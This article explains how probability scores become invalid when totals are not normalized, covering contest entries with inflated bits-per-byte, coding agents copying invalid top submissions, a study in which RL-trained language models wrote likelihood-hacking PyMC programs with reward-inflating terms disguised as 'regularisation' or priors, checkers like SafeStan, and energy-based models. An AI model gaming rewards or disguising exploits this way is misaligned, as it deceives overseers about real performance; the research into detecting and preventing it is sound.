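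OpenAI reports that when submissions outside the rules got unusually strong scores, other participants' agents sometimes copied them and continued the same invalid approach. This could happen without anyone intending to cheat or even understanding the flaw. An agent that chooses which public submission to build on by score alone will choose an invalid one if its inflated score is the highest. At times hundreds of submissions arrived in a day, too many for the organizers to inspect by hand, so OpenAI built an agent to flag suspicious ones for human review.

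### The same fault, one byte at a time

In April, a month after the ban, a new group of entries reported scores from 0.90 to 1.014. They mixed the language model with PPM-D, an older compression method that predicts each byte from the few bytes before it, and used no hashed token cache. leon2k2k2k, who had one of these entries, analyzed the group in *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution* and credited another participant, sharpobject, with spotting the invalid probabilities.

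The language model predicts tokens and PPM-D predicts bytes, so the entries had to convert token probabilities into byte probabilities. They split each token's log probability evenly over its bytes, so each byte of a k-byte token with probability p got p^(1/k). The product of these values is p, so the score is correct without PPM-D. But the byte values do not form a probability distribution. Suppose the model gives probability 0.25 to each of two two-byte tokens that start with "a", and 0.5 to the one-byte token "b". The byte "a" gets √0.25 + √0.25 = 1 and "b" gets 0.5, for a total of 1.5.

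The correct probability that the next byte is "a" is the sum of the probabilities of all tokens that start with "a", here 0.5. For later bytes in a token, one keeps only the tokens that match the bytes so far and divides by their combined probability. The two conversions lead to opposite conclusions about PPM-D:

| Method | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 1.083 |
| With PPM-D, cost split evenly | 1.032 |
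| With PPM-D, correct byte probabilities | 1.121 |

The token " today" in the phrase "and today it is 17" shows where the false gain came from. The language model's loss on this token was 8.85 nats. Splitting the loss evenly assigns 1.48 nats to each of the token's six bytes, including the leading space. But the model gave the space a probability close to 1, and did the same for "a" and "y" once it had processed " tod". Nearly all of the loss came from "t", "o" and "d". PPM-D also predicted the space, "a" and "y" well, so the even split made it appear to reduce the loss on those three bytes by more than 4 nats. Over the whole token, PPM-D appeared to reduce the loss by 3.99 nats, but with correct byte probabilities it increased the loss by 0.17 nats.

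### What a valid cache can still gain

Caches can still be useful. According to leon2k2k2k's history, the best final entry kept a small n-gram component that raised the probability of tokens the recent text strongly suggested. An earlier version of the component broke the first of the four conditions because two of its three parts checked whether the correct token started a new word before deciding whether to predict. Participants removed those two parts and kept the third, which looked only at the preceding 16 tokens.

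Normalizing the probabilities from a method like this takes little computation. If the cache picks one token in advance and multiplies its probability p by a factor c, the probabilities then add up to 1 + (c − 1)p. Dividing each one by that total makes them add up to one again, without summing over the whole vocabulary.

How much caches add is harder to say. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared the 429 submissions that scored below 1.10 and found that those using one kind of n-gram method averaged 0.080 bits per byte better than the rest, by far the largest difference for any technique. That figure is probably too high. It is nearly half of the entire verified improvement over six weeks, 0.166, which came from dozens of techniques together. Participants reported most of the scores themselves, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the cache from that of everything else in an entry.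 Paudel and Sheshappanavar dropped 48 scores below 0.9 because they suspected that test data had leaked into training, but inflated probabilities can also produce scores in the range they kept, between 0.9 and 1.1, as happened with newjordan's entry and the PPM-D group.

There is also reason to expect only small gains from a cache. As leon2k2k2k argues, a good language model already assigns high probability to the tokens that a cache predicts easily, such as the rest of a name that has appeared several times. A cache helps only where it adds information that the language model lacks.

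### Why a working decompressor settles the question

Bits per byte is supposed to measure the size of a compressed file, so one way to test a score is to ask for the file and a program that restores the original text from it.

Arithmetic coding is the standard way to turn probabilities into a file. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one segment per token, each as wide as the token's probability. It keeps the segment of the token that occurs, divides that segment in the same way for the next token, and repeats this until the text ends. The width of the last segment is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that occurred. Writing down a number inside that segment takes about −log₂(width) bits, which is the total penalty in the contest. In *you might misunderstand arithmetic coding*, purplesyringa explains that the estimated probabilities determine the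 output's length, though practical coders can do slightly worse. The decoder runs the same model, draws the same segments, and at each step picks the token whose segment contains the number.

If the probabilities sum to more than one, the segments can't fit without overlapping, and a number in the overlap could stand for two different texts.

No cleverer code gets around this, because of a result called the Kraft inequality. Suppose each symbol has a codeword made of bits, and no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a decoder can tell where each one ends. Of all long strings of bits, a fraction 2^(−ℓ) start with a given codeword of length ℓ. No string can start with two different codewords, so these fractions add up to at most one:

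Σ 2^(−ℓ) ≤ 1

Replacing each length ℓ with −log₂ p, the length implied by a model's claimed probability p, turns each term into p and the sum into Z. If Z is above one, therefore, no code with those lengths can exist.

If a model assigns 0.1 bits to each symbol in a two-symbol alphabet, the implied probabilities sum to 2 × 2^(−0.1) = 1.87, more than the maximum of 1. Real codewords have whole numbers of bits, but an average of 0.1 bits per symbol is impossible for long messages too. At that rate, each of the 2^100 possible messages of 100 symbols would be stored in ten bits. Only 1,024 different ten-bit files exist, so almost all the messages would have to share a file with others, and no decoder could tell them apart.

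A decoder also forces predictions to depend only on earlier tokens. It must compute the probabilities for the next token before it has that token, so it can't look up only that token's probability, check whether the token starts a new word, or use a cache filled from the rest of the text.

A decompression test would not have caught the contest's last scandal. On the final day, several entries beat the record because a widely copied script had put 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents into the training data. A model that has memorized part of a text can still decompress it correctly. The 16-megabyte limit on file size gives some protection, since a file that size can hold at most 0.85 bits for each byte of the test text. But entries compete over thousandths of a bit, so this leaves plenty of room for cheating.

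Decoding also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, while scoring needs only one cache lookup per position. Idan3011's entry, which had a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, looked up every token and finished its test in 193 seconds, within the 600-second limit. Many later entries used vocabularies of 8,192 tokens, which need eight times as many lookups per position.

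The larger slowdown comes from decoding in order. A scoring program has the whole text and can process thousands of positions at once, but a decoder must recover each token before it can predict the next. To decode 63 million tokens in ten minutes, it would have to recover about 105,000 per second. It could decode many documents in parallel, but not if they share a cache, because the predictions for one document then depend on the documents before it. The decoder must also reproduce the encoder's probabilities exactly, since a rounding difference can shift a segment's boundary and garble everything that follows. In *L3TC*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues attribute the lack of interest in learned models as practical text compressors to the models' complexity.

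Organizers could reduce the work by decoding only a sample, but a fair sample would have to include passages from late in the text, with the cache in the state it had reached by then. A hashed cache starts empty and fills up during the test. After the first thousand tokens, a table with a million buckets has a load of about 0.001, and Z for a context that has occurred once is only about 2. By the end, Z for such a context is about 1,007.

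## Language models that write statistical models

In Parameter Golf, people and coding agents searched for high scores, often without knowing that their probabilities were invalid. Karwowski and colleagues studied the same failure in reinforcement learning. They trained a language model to write statistical models, and rewarded it with the log score each statistical model computed for some data. Within a few training steps, some of the statistical models had scores that no valid model could reach.

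The work grew out of plans to automate science. An AI system that proposes theories needs a language to write them in, and probabilistic programming languages are a candidate because they can express many kinds of model. A probabilistic program is a program with random steps that describes how data might arise. Statisticians write such programs in languages like Stan and PyMC, and the software infers the unknown quantities from the data.

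### Sample, observe and score

Three instructions define the statistical model. "Sample" draws an unknown quantity at random from a distribution. "Observe" multiplies the weight of the current run by the probability (or density) that a distribution gives a data point. "Score" multiplies the weight by any number the programmer chooses.

Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads three times. An honest program samples the probability of heads, p, uniformly between 0 and 1, and then observes each flip. A run that draws p = 0.9 ends with weight 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and a run that draws p = 0.5 ends with weight 0.5³ = 0.125. The average weight over all possible runs is the marginal likelihood m(y), the probability that the program assigns to the data y after averaging over its unknown quantities. Here it is the integral of p³ from 0 to 1, which is 1/4.

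The logarithm of m(y) is therefore a log score. It is an attractive reward because a vague program has to spread its probability over many data sets, so it gives little to the one that occurred. The same quantity can guide a search without any training. *Sequential Monte Carlo Program Synthesis with Refinement Proposals* (2026) describes a method that looks for a deterministic program by searching over probabilistic ones, using the marginal likelihood of the input-output examples to measure how close each candidate is.

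The score instruction exists because most users never look at m(y). They want to know which values of p are plausible given the data, and this depends only on the relative weights of the runs, so a constant factor cancels out. PyMC calls its version a Potential, Stan has a statement that adds any expression to the log weight, and most other probabilistic languages offer something similar. Stan also drops constant factors by default. Karwowski and colleagues had to switch this off when they used Stan, because for a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the missing constant would have added 0.92 nats per data point to the score of an honest program.

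### The definition

A program assigns a marginal likelihood to every data set that could have occurred, including those that didn't, so its total mass is

Z = Σ m(y), over all possible data sets y

If the program describes a real statistical model, Z is 1. Karwowski and colleagues say a program exhibits likelihood hacking if Z differs from 1 for at least one setting of its other inputs, such as the predictor variables in a regression. One bad setting is enough because training could push a policy towards it.

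A program counts as likelihood hacking if its Z differs from 1, whichever instructions it uses. A program whose score terms happen to leave Z at 1 still defines a valid distribution over data sets, so its log score is a valid log-likelihood. A program with Z below 1 counts as likelihood hacking even though this usually lowers its score.

### How the exploits work

Karwowski and colleagues describe several ways to break normalization. The table shows them applied to the coin program, for three heads (HHH) and for two heads followed by a tail (HHT).

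| Program | Log score for HHH | Log score for HHT | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −1.39 | −2.48 | 1 |
| Observes each flip twice | −1.95 | −4.65 | 0.34 |
| Adds each flip's distribution to itself | 0.69 | −0.41 | 8 |
| Adds a constant score of 9.21 | 7.82 | 6.73 | 10,000 |
| Computes p from the flip itself | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Observing a data point twice squares its probability. Probabilities are at most one, so with coin flips this can only lower the score. With continuous data it can raise the score, because densities can exceed one, but only if the program makes narrow predictions. The square of a normal density with standard deviation σ has area 1/(2σ√π), which is 0.28 for σ = 1 but 2.8 for σ = 0.1.

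Mixing two distributions is a standard technique that takes their weighted average, so the total stays at one. Adding them looks similar, but the total becomes two, and with three flips it becomes 2³ = 8.

The score instruction gives the policy the most freedom. One program from the training runs used it to add the term −10 log(|p − 0.5| + 0.000001), labelled "regularisation". Like a normal regularization penalty, the term discourages extreme values of p, but it adds 138 nats when p is exactly one half. Although few values of p are close enough to one half to add that much, averaging over the program's distribution for p gives a log Z of about 123.

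Other programs disguised their terms differently. One labelled its term "bias_prior". Another added 10 nats if p was close to one half and subtracted 1,000 otherwise. Three programs, from two separate training runs, arrived at the same term, −log p − log(1 − p), which adds at least 1.39 nats whatever p is. In a related regression experiment, a program multiplied its weight by σ/e, where σ is the size of the noise. A code comment described this as an optional prior to make the model easier to estimate. The program drew σ from a distribution with an infinite mean, so the program's total mass was also infinite.

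The last exploit in the table needs no score term. The program computed p by taking the logit of the flip, dividing it by a positive random number and applying the inverse logit. The logit of 1 is plus infinity and the logit of 0 is minus infinity, and dividing by a positive number changes neither, so in exact arithmetic p always equals the flip. Like the contest's hashed caches, the program gives a probability of one to whatever happened. Its log score is exactly zero, the most a valid program could get on coin flips, so a test for scores above zero would miss it.

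Some suspicious lines have no effect on the reward. One program with a reward of 20 nats observed the flips twice, the second time as draws from a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. That distribution has density one on the interval, so the second observation multiplied the weight by one. The reward came from a score term elsewhere in the program.

### The training runs

In the main experiment, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to write PyMC programs for three coin flips. For each prompt, they drew a bias uniformly between 0 and 1 and flipped a simulated coin with that bias three times. They estimated m(y) with sequential Monte Carlo, a method that follows a set of weighted random samples, here 500. The reward was log m(y), capped at 20 nats.

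The honest program in the table matches this procedure exactly, so it has the best expected score a valid program can have, −1.94 nats. A program that assumes a fair coin scores −2.08 nats, so the policy could gain at most 0.14 nats over it by doing better statistics.

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several programs for each prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely, in proportion to the margin. If a program at the 20-nat cap appeared in a large group of honest ones, it would score above the average by more than a hundred times 0.14 nats.

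With three flips there are only eight possible data sets, so the researchers could check normalization directly. For each program in a sample, they estimated m(y) for all eight data sets, summed the estimates to get Z, and flagged the program if log Z was more than 0.05 from zero. In both runs, they found non-normalized programs by step 5.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs (the code ran) | 17,522 | 17,042 |
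| With a score term | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
| With a reward above zero | 64 (0.37%) | 42 (0.25%) |
| At the 20-nat cap | 5 | 12 |

The most striking programs received rewards of about 5 to 20 nats, while a valid program can receive at most zero. Because the rewards were estimates, Karwowski and colleagues also audited 108 programs with positive rewards from these runs, including two from unfinished final steps. They found numerical evidence of likelihood hacking in 86 programs and were unable to reach a conclusion about the other 22.

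These numbers show that the exploits exist and that a small model can write them. They are weaker evidence that training caused the exploits. The highest failure rates in the normalization check were 12.5% and 20%, but each check covered only five to ten programs, so each rate represents one or two failing programs. One exploit, worth 7.62 nats, appeared at step 0, before the first model update. Programs with positive rewards stayed well below 1% of the total, so neither run converged on the exploit.

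The prompt also helped by listing Potentials and custom densities among the allowed constructs, so the policy did not have to find them itself. For comparison, the researchers sampled 1,400 programs from seven untrained language models, and simple pattern checks flagged 0.79% of the programs. The seven models did not include Qwen3-4B, and the pattern checks measured something different from the normalization check, so the two rates are hard to compare. Karwowski and colleagues nevertheless state in the abstract of the conference version that training drove violations "well above the untrained-model baseline". The revised preprint claims only that exploits appeared within the first few steps of both runs.

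### A second attempt, in Stan

An appendix describes a harder task, in which a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote Stan programs for a regression with one predictor. The reward was the average log density of held-out data points, given the training points. The most extreme program received a reward of 1,841.57, compared with an average of −2.86.

The program added the squared distance between each data point and the fitted line to the score, whereas a normal model subtracts half of it. Points far from the line therefore raised the score instead of lowering it, and a point 10 units away contributed 100 nats. The contribution has no upper limit, so neither does the total mass.

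Training did not amplify this exploit much either. The share of groups containing a likelihood-hacking program rose slightly over the 200 steps, but the 95% confidence interval for the trend included zero. The model's output also lost variety, and by the end only about 5% of its programs were distinct. Most of them were ordinary regressions with unremarkable scores. Karwowski and colleagues write that they could not train the model to internalize the high-scoring exploits.

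The prompts here also contained hints. One of the eight instruction texts included an example, described as a "compact high-score pattern", that scored the same data twice with unnormalized densities.

### A language in which the mass is always one

Detecting invalid programs one at a time requires computing Z, which is easy for three coin flips and hard for most real models. Karwowski and colleagues instead define a small language in which nobody can write a likelihood-hacking program. It differs from ordinary probabilistic languages in three rules:

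1. The program must observe each data point exactly once, and cannot use it for anything else until then.
2. There is no score instruction.
3. Distributions cannot be added together, although they can be mixed.

The rules are part of the language's type system, which classifies every expression and restricts how expressions can combine. A program that follows all the typing rules is well-typed, and a computer can check this without running the program.

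After observing a data point, the program may use it freely. For example, it can observe today's weather and then make the probability of rain tomorrow depend on that observation. This follows the chain rule of probability, m(y₁, y₂) = m(y₁) · m(y₂ | y₁), and causes no trouble because the first factor is already fixed when the second uses y₁.

The proof that Z is always 1 works by induction. It shows that the simplest programs have Z = 1, and then that every permitted way of combining programs preserves this.

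The simplest programs return a value, sample from a distribution or observe a data point. The first two involve no data, and their weights average to 1. For an observation, m(x) is the probability or density that some distribution assigns to the data point x. That distribution can't depend on x, because the program has not observed x yet, and it can't be a sum of distributions, so m(x) sums or integrates to 1 over all x.

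Now suppose a program runs part A, stores the result as v and then runs part B, which may use v. Since no data point appears in both parts, call A's data x₁ and B's data x₂. Let w(v | x₁) be the weight of all runs of A that end with the value v. The marginal likelihood of the whole program is

m(x₁, x₂) = ∫ w(v | x₁) · m_B(x₂ | v) dv

We first sum this over all possible x₂. By assumption, part B has total mass 1 for every fixed v, so the second factor becomes 1. This leaves the integral of w(v | x₁), which is the marginal likelihood of x₁ under A alone. By assumption, that also sums to 1 over all x₁.

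This argument would fail if both parts observed the same data point x. We would then have a single sum over x of the product m_A(x) · m_B(x), and that sum need not equal 1.

The last case is a program that chooses between two branches. Suppose the choice itself uses data x₀ and leads to the first branch with weight w₁(x₀) and to the second with weight w₂(x₀). Both branches must observe the same remaining data x, so that

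m(x₀, x) = w₁(x₀) · m₁(x) + w₂(x₀) · m₂(x)

Over x, m₁ and m₂ each sum to 1, which leaves w₁(x₀) + w₂(x₀). This is the marginal likelihood of x₀ in the part that makes the choice, and it sums to 1 over x₀. If one branch could skip a coin flip, it would give weight 1 to both heads and tails, for a total of 2.

These cases cover every program the language allows, so the guarantee holds however long the policy trains and however many programs it tries. With log Z fixed at zero, the policy can no longer increase its reward by changing the scale of its probabilities.

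The rules also exclude harmless programs, such as the one that observed the flips a second time under a uniform distribution. The language is also idealized. It computes with exact real numbers, has no recursion, and replaces invalid parameter values with valid ones. For example, it gives a normal distribution with a negative standard deviation a standard deviation of 1.

The rules also don't stop a well-typed program from placing narrow, properly normalized spikes on the recorded values of rounded measurements. The coin experiments avoid this problem because they use only whole outcomes.

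### From the proof to PyMC and Stan

Karwowski and colleagues built two checkers for real languages. SafePyMC examines a finished PyMC model before any statistical computation begins. It rejects models that contain Potentials or unrestricted custom densities, and models whose observations don't come from the supplied data. It cannot be complete, because PyMC programs are Python programs, which can alter almost anything while they run. The three checks also do not obviously exclude the exploit that computes p from the flip, because that program has no Potential or custom density and observes the supplied data.

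SafeStan checks the text of a Stan program, and Stan's stricter syntax allows stronger guarantees. The user names the data variables to protect. Each must appear exactly once on the left side of an observation statement, with a built-in distribution on the right, and the program cannot read the variable before that point. This rules out computing p from the flip. Every unknown parameter must also have exactly one built-in distribution. SafeStan forbids all statements that change the log weight directly, as well as observations inside loops, where one line of code could count the same data many times.

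### How much the checkers have proved

SafePyMC rejected all 20 exploits in a curated test set and accepted the honest coin program. The researchers had picked the exploits from the programs with the highest rewards, which relied on Potentials, so a rule against Potentials was enough to catch them. Because the test included only one honest program, it is weak evidence of how often SafePyMC rejects valid models. SafePyMC also processed 37,339 programs from the training runs without crashing and rejected all 116 that had positive rewards.

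Putting a checker inside the training loop is a harder test because the policy can adapt to it. In one 12-step run, the researchers translated each PyMC program into Stan and checked the result against SafeStan's conditions. The checker flagged 8 of 4,800 programs. Pattern checks found seven that injected scores, and the SafeStan compiler found one that let the model branch on the data. In another 12-step run, the language model GPT-5.2 judged 9,600 programs and flagged five, each of which received a penalty of −100.

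One of those five contained a score term that increased log Z by slightly less than 0.05, so the enumeration check had not flagged it. The judge identified the term from the code. Such a judge offers no guarantee, but it doesn't need a numerical threshold.

With so few penalties, it is unclear whether the gates suppressed any violations. In a sample of programs from the coin experiments, the enumeration check flagged 11 of 961 from six runs without a gate and none of 638 from three runs with one. At the ungated rate of 1.1%, the 638 programs would contain about seven violations, so the difference is probably real if the runs were otherwise alike. However, most of the gated programs came from runs with the language model judge. Only 218 came from the run with SafeStan's conditions. At the ungated rate, a sample of that size would contain 2.5 violations on average, and it would contain none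 about 8% of the time even if the gate had no effect.

The conference abstract states that SafeStan "suppresses LH [likelihood hacking] under optimisation pressure". The preprint's discussion claims only that a gate would likely suppress the known exploits if someone deployed it where likelihood hacking does emerge. The case for SafeStan therefore rests mainly on the proof and on how faithfully the checker applies the proof's conditions to a much larger language.

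### What the restrictions cost

Statisticians also have legitimate uses for the constructs that SafeStan forbids. A score term can express expert knowledge that fits no standard distribution, and a valid model can use the same measurement in two places. To find out how much SafeStan excludes, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 different Stan models from textbooks, tutorials, conference talks and public databases. They had a language model try to translate each one into SafeStan, then ran the originals and the translations to check that the results matched.

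| Result | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 315 | 27% |
| Accepted after minor rewriting | 406 | 35% |
| Needs a major change | 442 | 38% |

The first two rows make up the 62% that the study counts as compatible. Minor rewriting means mechanical edits such as reordering statements or replacing a loop with a single statement about a whole list. The share varies by source, from 49% for a curated database of test problems to 88% for one statistician's collection of case studies. That collection contains a quarter of all the models, and the overall figure falls to 53% without it. But the researchers verified the successful translations and could not verify the failures in the same way, so a better translator might be able to translate some of those models.

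Two changes would add another 204 models and raise the share to a projected 79.5%. Forty models need a built-in instruction for mixing distributions. Stan has no general one, so its users write mixtures with the forbidden score statement. The safe language already has such an instruction, and adding it to SafeStan would not weaken the guarantee.

The other 164 models use improper priors, which are flat distributions over an infinite range with infinite total mass. They often work well for estimating parameters, but they leave the marginal likelihood undefined. Karwowski and colleagues suggest replacing them with wide, proper distributions, which a program could do automatically. But when the marginal likelihood is the reward, the choice of width would influence which model gets the highest reward. If a flat prior is already much wider than the range of values that fit the data, making it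 ten times wider divides m(y) by about ten for each parameter, a loss of about 2.3 nats in log m(y), while the estimates hardly change.

The remaining models are more varied, and many compute the probability of their data with a custom algorithm. Examples include models of animal populations based on recaptured individuals and models of survival studies in which some patients are still alive at the end. SafeStan would need a trusted built-in distribution for each type.

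### Checking statistical quality instead

*RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) also restricts what a language model can write in PyMC, but its purpose is to help small language models produce programs that run and give reliable estimates. A typical error is supplying a variance where PyMC expects a standard deviation, which causes no syntax error but specifies the wrong statistical model.

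RefineStat checks each statement as the language model writes it. The statement must parse, use existing distributions with correctly named parameters, give those parameters valid types and values, and refer only to variables already defined. The language model rewrites any statement that fails. RefineStat then fits the finished program to the data and applies seven diagnostics, most of which test whether the random sampling has converged and adequately explored the plausible values. If the program passes fewer than five, the language model rewrites either the part that describes the unknown quantities or the part that describes the data.

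RefineStat picks the passing program that best predicts each data point from all the others. This criterion is less vulnerable to score injection than the marginal likelihood. A constant score term multiplies the weight of every run equally, so it leaves the estimates and predictions unchanged.

Other exploits would still work. The program that computes p from the flip predicts every data point perfectly, even when the fit leaves that point out. It would probably pass the diagnostics, because its random quantities are easy to sample and have no effect on the data. RefineStat's rule that variables must exist before use doesn't exclude it, since the data exist from the start. A custom density with a total mass of two would still gain 0.69 nats per data point.

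Kanda and colleagues had little reason to guard against this. They choose among a few candidates without training the language model, so the optimization pressure is much weaker than in reinforcement learning. SafeStan, by contrast, would accept a program that confuses variance with standard deviation, because the resulting density still has a total mass of one. It would rely on the log score to penalize the program's worse predictions.

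## Energy-based models and the missing normalizing constant

SafeStan can keep the total mass at one because its programs combine distributions that are already normalized. An energy-based model has no normalized parts to start from. It is a function, usually a neural network, that gives each possible outcome x a number E(x), its energy. Lower energy means higher probability:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z is the sum or integral of exp(−E(x)) over all outcomes

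Any network that outputs one number defines a distribution in this way, as long as Z is finite. Energies are easy to combine, because adding two of them multiplies the unnormalized probabilities. In *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) added the energies for "strawberry" and "petri dish" and generated images that contain both.

The difficulty is computing Z, which physicists call the partition function. There are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and Z has a term for each. Some models have shortcuts, but deep networks generally don't. In a restricted Boltzmann machine, an early kind of energy-based model that links the pixels to a layer of hidden on-off units, algebra reduces Z to one term per setting of the hidden units. A computer can add up the roughly one million terms for 20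 hidden units, but not the roughly 10^150 terms for 500.

### What happens if the constant is free

*Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) proposed learning the normalizing constant from data like any other parameter. The log score can't be used for this. Take the model q(x) = exp(c − x²/2), where c is free, and suppose the data come from a standard normal distribution. The average of x² is then 1, so the average log score is c − 0.5, which grows without limit as c increases.

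This model already has exactly the right shape. Its total mass is Z = exp(c)·√(2π), which equals one only at c = −½ log(2π) = −0.92, where the average score is −1.42. But adding one unit to c raises the score by one nat, whatever the data are. *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) points out that the likelihood can therefore grow without limit, so maximum likelihood cannot estimate shape and scale separately.

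### Fixing the constant by classification

Their method trains the model to tell real data from artificial noise:

1. Choose a noise distribution with a known density n(x), and draw as many noise points as there are data points.
2. Mix the two sets. By Bayes' rule, if the model q were right, the probability that a point x is real would be r(x) = q(x)/(q(x) + n(x)).
3. Score the model by the average of log r(x) over the data plus the average of log(1 − r(x)) over the noise.
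4. Adjust the shape of q and the constant c together to maximize this score.

Raising c makes every point look more like real data. This improves the first average and worsens the second. If h is the true density, the derivative of the expected score with respect to c is

∫ n(x)·(h(x) − q(x)) / (q(x) + n(x)) dx

If q has the right shape but total mass Z, then q = Z·h and the derivative is (1 − Z) times a positive number. Maximizing the score therefore raises c when Z is below one and lowers it when Z is above one. The table shows this for the normal example, with noise also drawn from a standard normal.

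| c | Z | Average log score | Noise-contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.34 | −2.50 | −1.67 |
| −0.92 | 1 | −1.42 | −1.39 |
| 0 | 2.5 | −0.50 | −1.59 |
| 10 | 55,000 | 9.50 | −10.92 |

Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove that with unlimited data and no restriction on q, the objective's only maximum is the true density, so the best q has total mass one without being constrained to. If q has a limited number of parameters, the guarantee also requires that some setting of them produce the true density.

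The noise density n sets the scale of q, so n must itself be normalized. If a program overstated n by a factor of two everywhere, the best q would have a total mass of two. The noise must also cover every region where data can occur. If all the data were positive and all the noise negative, raising q over the positive numbers would improve the score without any penalty, and the normalizing constant would again be undetermined.

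The model learns little from noise that is too easy to distinguish from the data. Gutmann and Hyvärinen therefore recommend noise that resembles the data, and using as much of it as the computer can handle. Olmin, Lindqvist and colleagues (2024), in *On the connection between Noise-Contrastive Estimation and Contrastive Divergence*, argue that for two later variants the noise should resemble the current model instead. Sonobe, Sugasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models*, give Z a probability distribution, so that uncertainty about the constant carries over into the other estimates. Their method can also draw new noise at every step, which makes the result depend less on any one noise sample.

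The mass-penalized log score also fixes the constant. *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching* (Hyvärinen, 2005) avoids it instead, using a slope-based score.

### The likelihood gradient and its precondition

Maximum likelihood can still train an energy-based model if the formula keeps the term log Z. The log-likelihood of x is −E(x) − log Z. When a parameter θ of the network changes, log Z changes at the rate

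∂ log Z/∂θ = (1/Z) ∫ exp(−E(x))·(−∂E/∂θ) dx = −(average of ∂E/∂θ over samples from the model)

because exp(−E(x))/Z is the model's own density. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is therefore

(average of ∂E/∂θ over model samples) − (average of ∂E/∂θ over data)

Training lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of the model's samples until the two averages match. Z no longer appears in the formula, and adding a constant to the energy has no benefit. In the normal example, E = x²/2 − c, so ∂E/∂c is −1 at every point and the averages over the data and the samples cancel. Nothing then fixes the overall level of the energy, so Lee and colleagues add a small penalty on large energies to stop it drifting.

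The precondition now applies to the sampling process, which must draw its samples from the model. If the model puts too much probability on a region, correct samples land there and training raises the energy, but if the sampler never reaches that region, the error stays.

The usual program uses Langevin dynamics, which starts from a random point and repeatedly takes a small step towards lower energy, plus a little random noise. With enough sufficiently small steps, the points follow the model's distribution. For images this can take a very long time, because a run tends to get stuck near one group of similar images, so in practice researchers stop after a fixed number of steps.

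For example, if the data are standard normal and the energy is kx²/2, the correct value of k is 1. Each run starts from a normal distribution with standard deviation 4 and lasts 100 steps. Each step moves the point downhill by 0.001 times the slope of the energy and adds noise with variance 0.002. At k = 1, the points barely move in 100 steps, so their spread is still far too wide, and training makes the energy steeper. It settles at k ≈ 14, where the points have a standard deviation of exactly 1 at step 100.

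The samples are now perfect, but the energy is wrong. With longer runs, the standard deviation of samples from the same energy would shrink to 0.27. The trained model's density gives the data a log-likelihood of −6.65 nats, compared with −1.42 for the true density. Each run would need more than 3,500 steps to get k within 1% of the correct value.

### Realistic images from an invalid density

*On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues, 2020) found that the same thing happens with real images. Convolutional networks trained with 100 Langevin steps from pure noise produced realistic faces and flowers in these short runs. Much longer runs from the same networks produced oversaturated, unrealistic images with far lower energy than any real photograph. The networks therefore assigned most of their probability to images unlike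 the training data, and the paper concludes that the networks do not approximate the density of that data. It reports the same defect in every earlier model of this kind that it examined.

Its explanation resembles the calculation above. Training adjusts the slope of the energy so that the fixed number of steps just covers the distance from noise to a realistic image. Using more steps makes the slope proportionally gentler, and the runs still stop before converging.

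The paper also describes networks whose long sampling runs stayed realistic. Training them took about 20,000 sampling steps per update when each run started from noise. Continuing from a store of 10,000 partly finished images reduced this to 500, but the step size had to match the scale of the data closely, and Adam, a popular optimizer, appeared to interfere.

In the companion paper *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) defend the short runs. They concede that the method learns "a wrong sampler of a wrong model", but propose to keep the sampler and discard the energy. When training converges, the average of ∂E/∂θ over the short-run samples equals its average over the data. If the energy is a weighted sum of fixed image features, the generated images therefore have the same average features as the real ones. The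 sampler can also reconstruct a given photograph and blend smoothly between two faces, which a fully converged sampler could not do because its output would no longer depend on its starting point.

This is a good defense of the sampler as an image generator, but it is a weaker claim than having learned the distribution, since many distributions share the same average features. The log score is also unavailable, because the probability that a short run ends at a particular image is hard to calculate.

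### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Short-run training now works at a much larger scale. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues reported a model that generates varied photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, using 40 steps during training and 60 after training. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. Their model scored 3.82, compared with 5.9 to 9.6 for diffusion and flow models of similar size that did not use guidance, a common technique for improving those models' samples.

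The sampling precondition still doesn't hold. Lee and colleagues call their sampler biased, and add a training term to bring its output closer to the model's distribution. Extending the runs towards 120 steps made individual images sharper and more typical of their class, but reduced variety and worsened the FID. That fits the older finding that these energies are too concentrated, although 120 steps is far too few to show where the runs would end up. The energy still separated unfamiliar kinds of images from familiar ones with an average score of 0.717, compared with 0.5 for guessing and at most 0.598 for the diffusion and flow models. That test uses only relative energies, so it doesn't show that the density is right.

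A different method learns the constant without drawing samples from the model. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) give the network a noisy image and its noise level. One training objective fits the slope of the energy with respect to the image, as in diffusion models. A second fits how the energy changes as the noise increases. Adding noise preserves total probability, so if the second fit is right, Z is the same at every noise level. At the highest level, the images are almost pure Gaussian noise, whose average energy has a known formula. Shifting the network's energy to match that value sets the constant for every level, including zero noise.

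*Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026) extends this to the correlated noise that arises in deblurring images or filling in missing parts, and sets the constant the same way.

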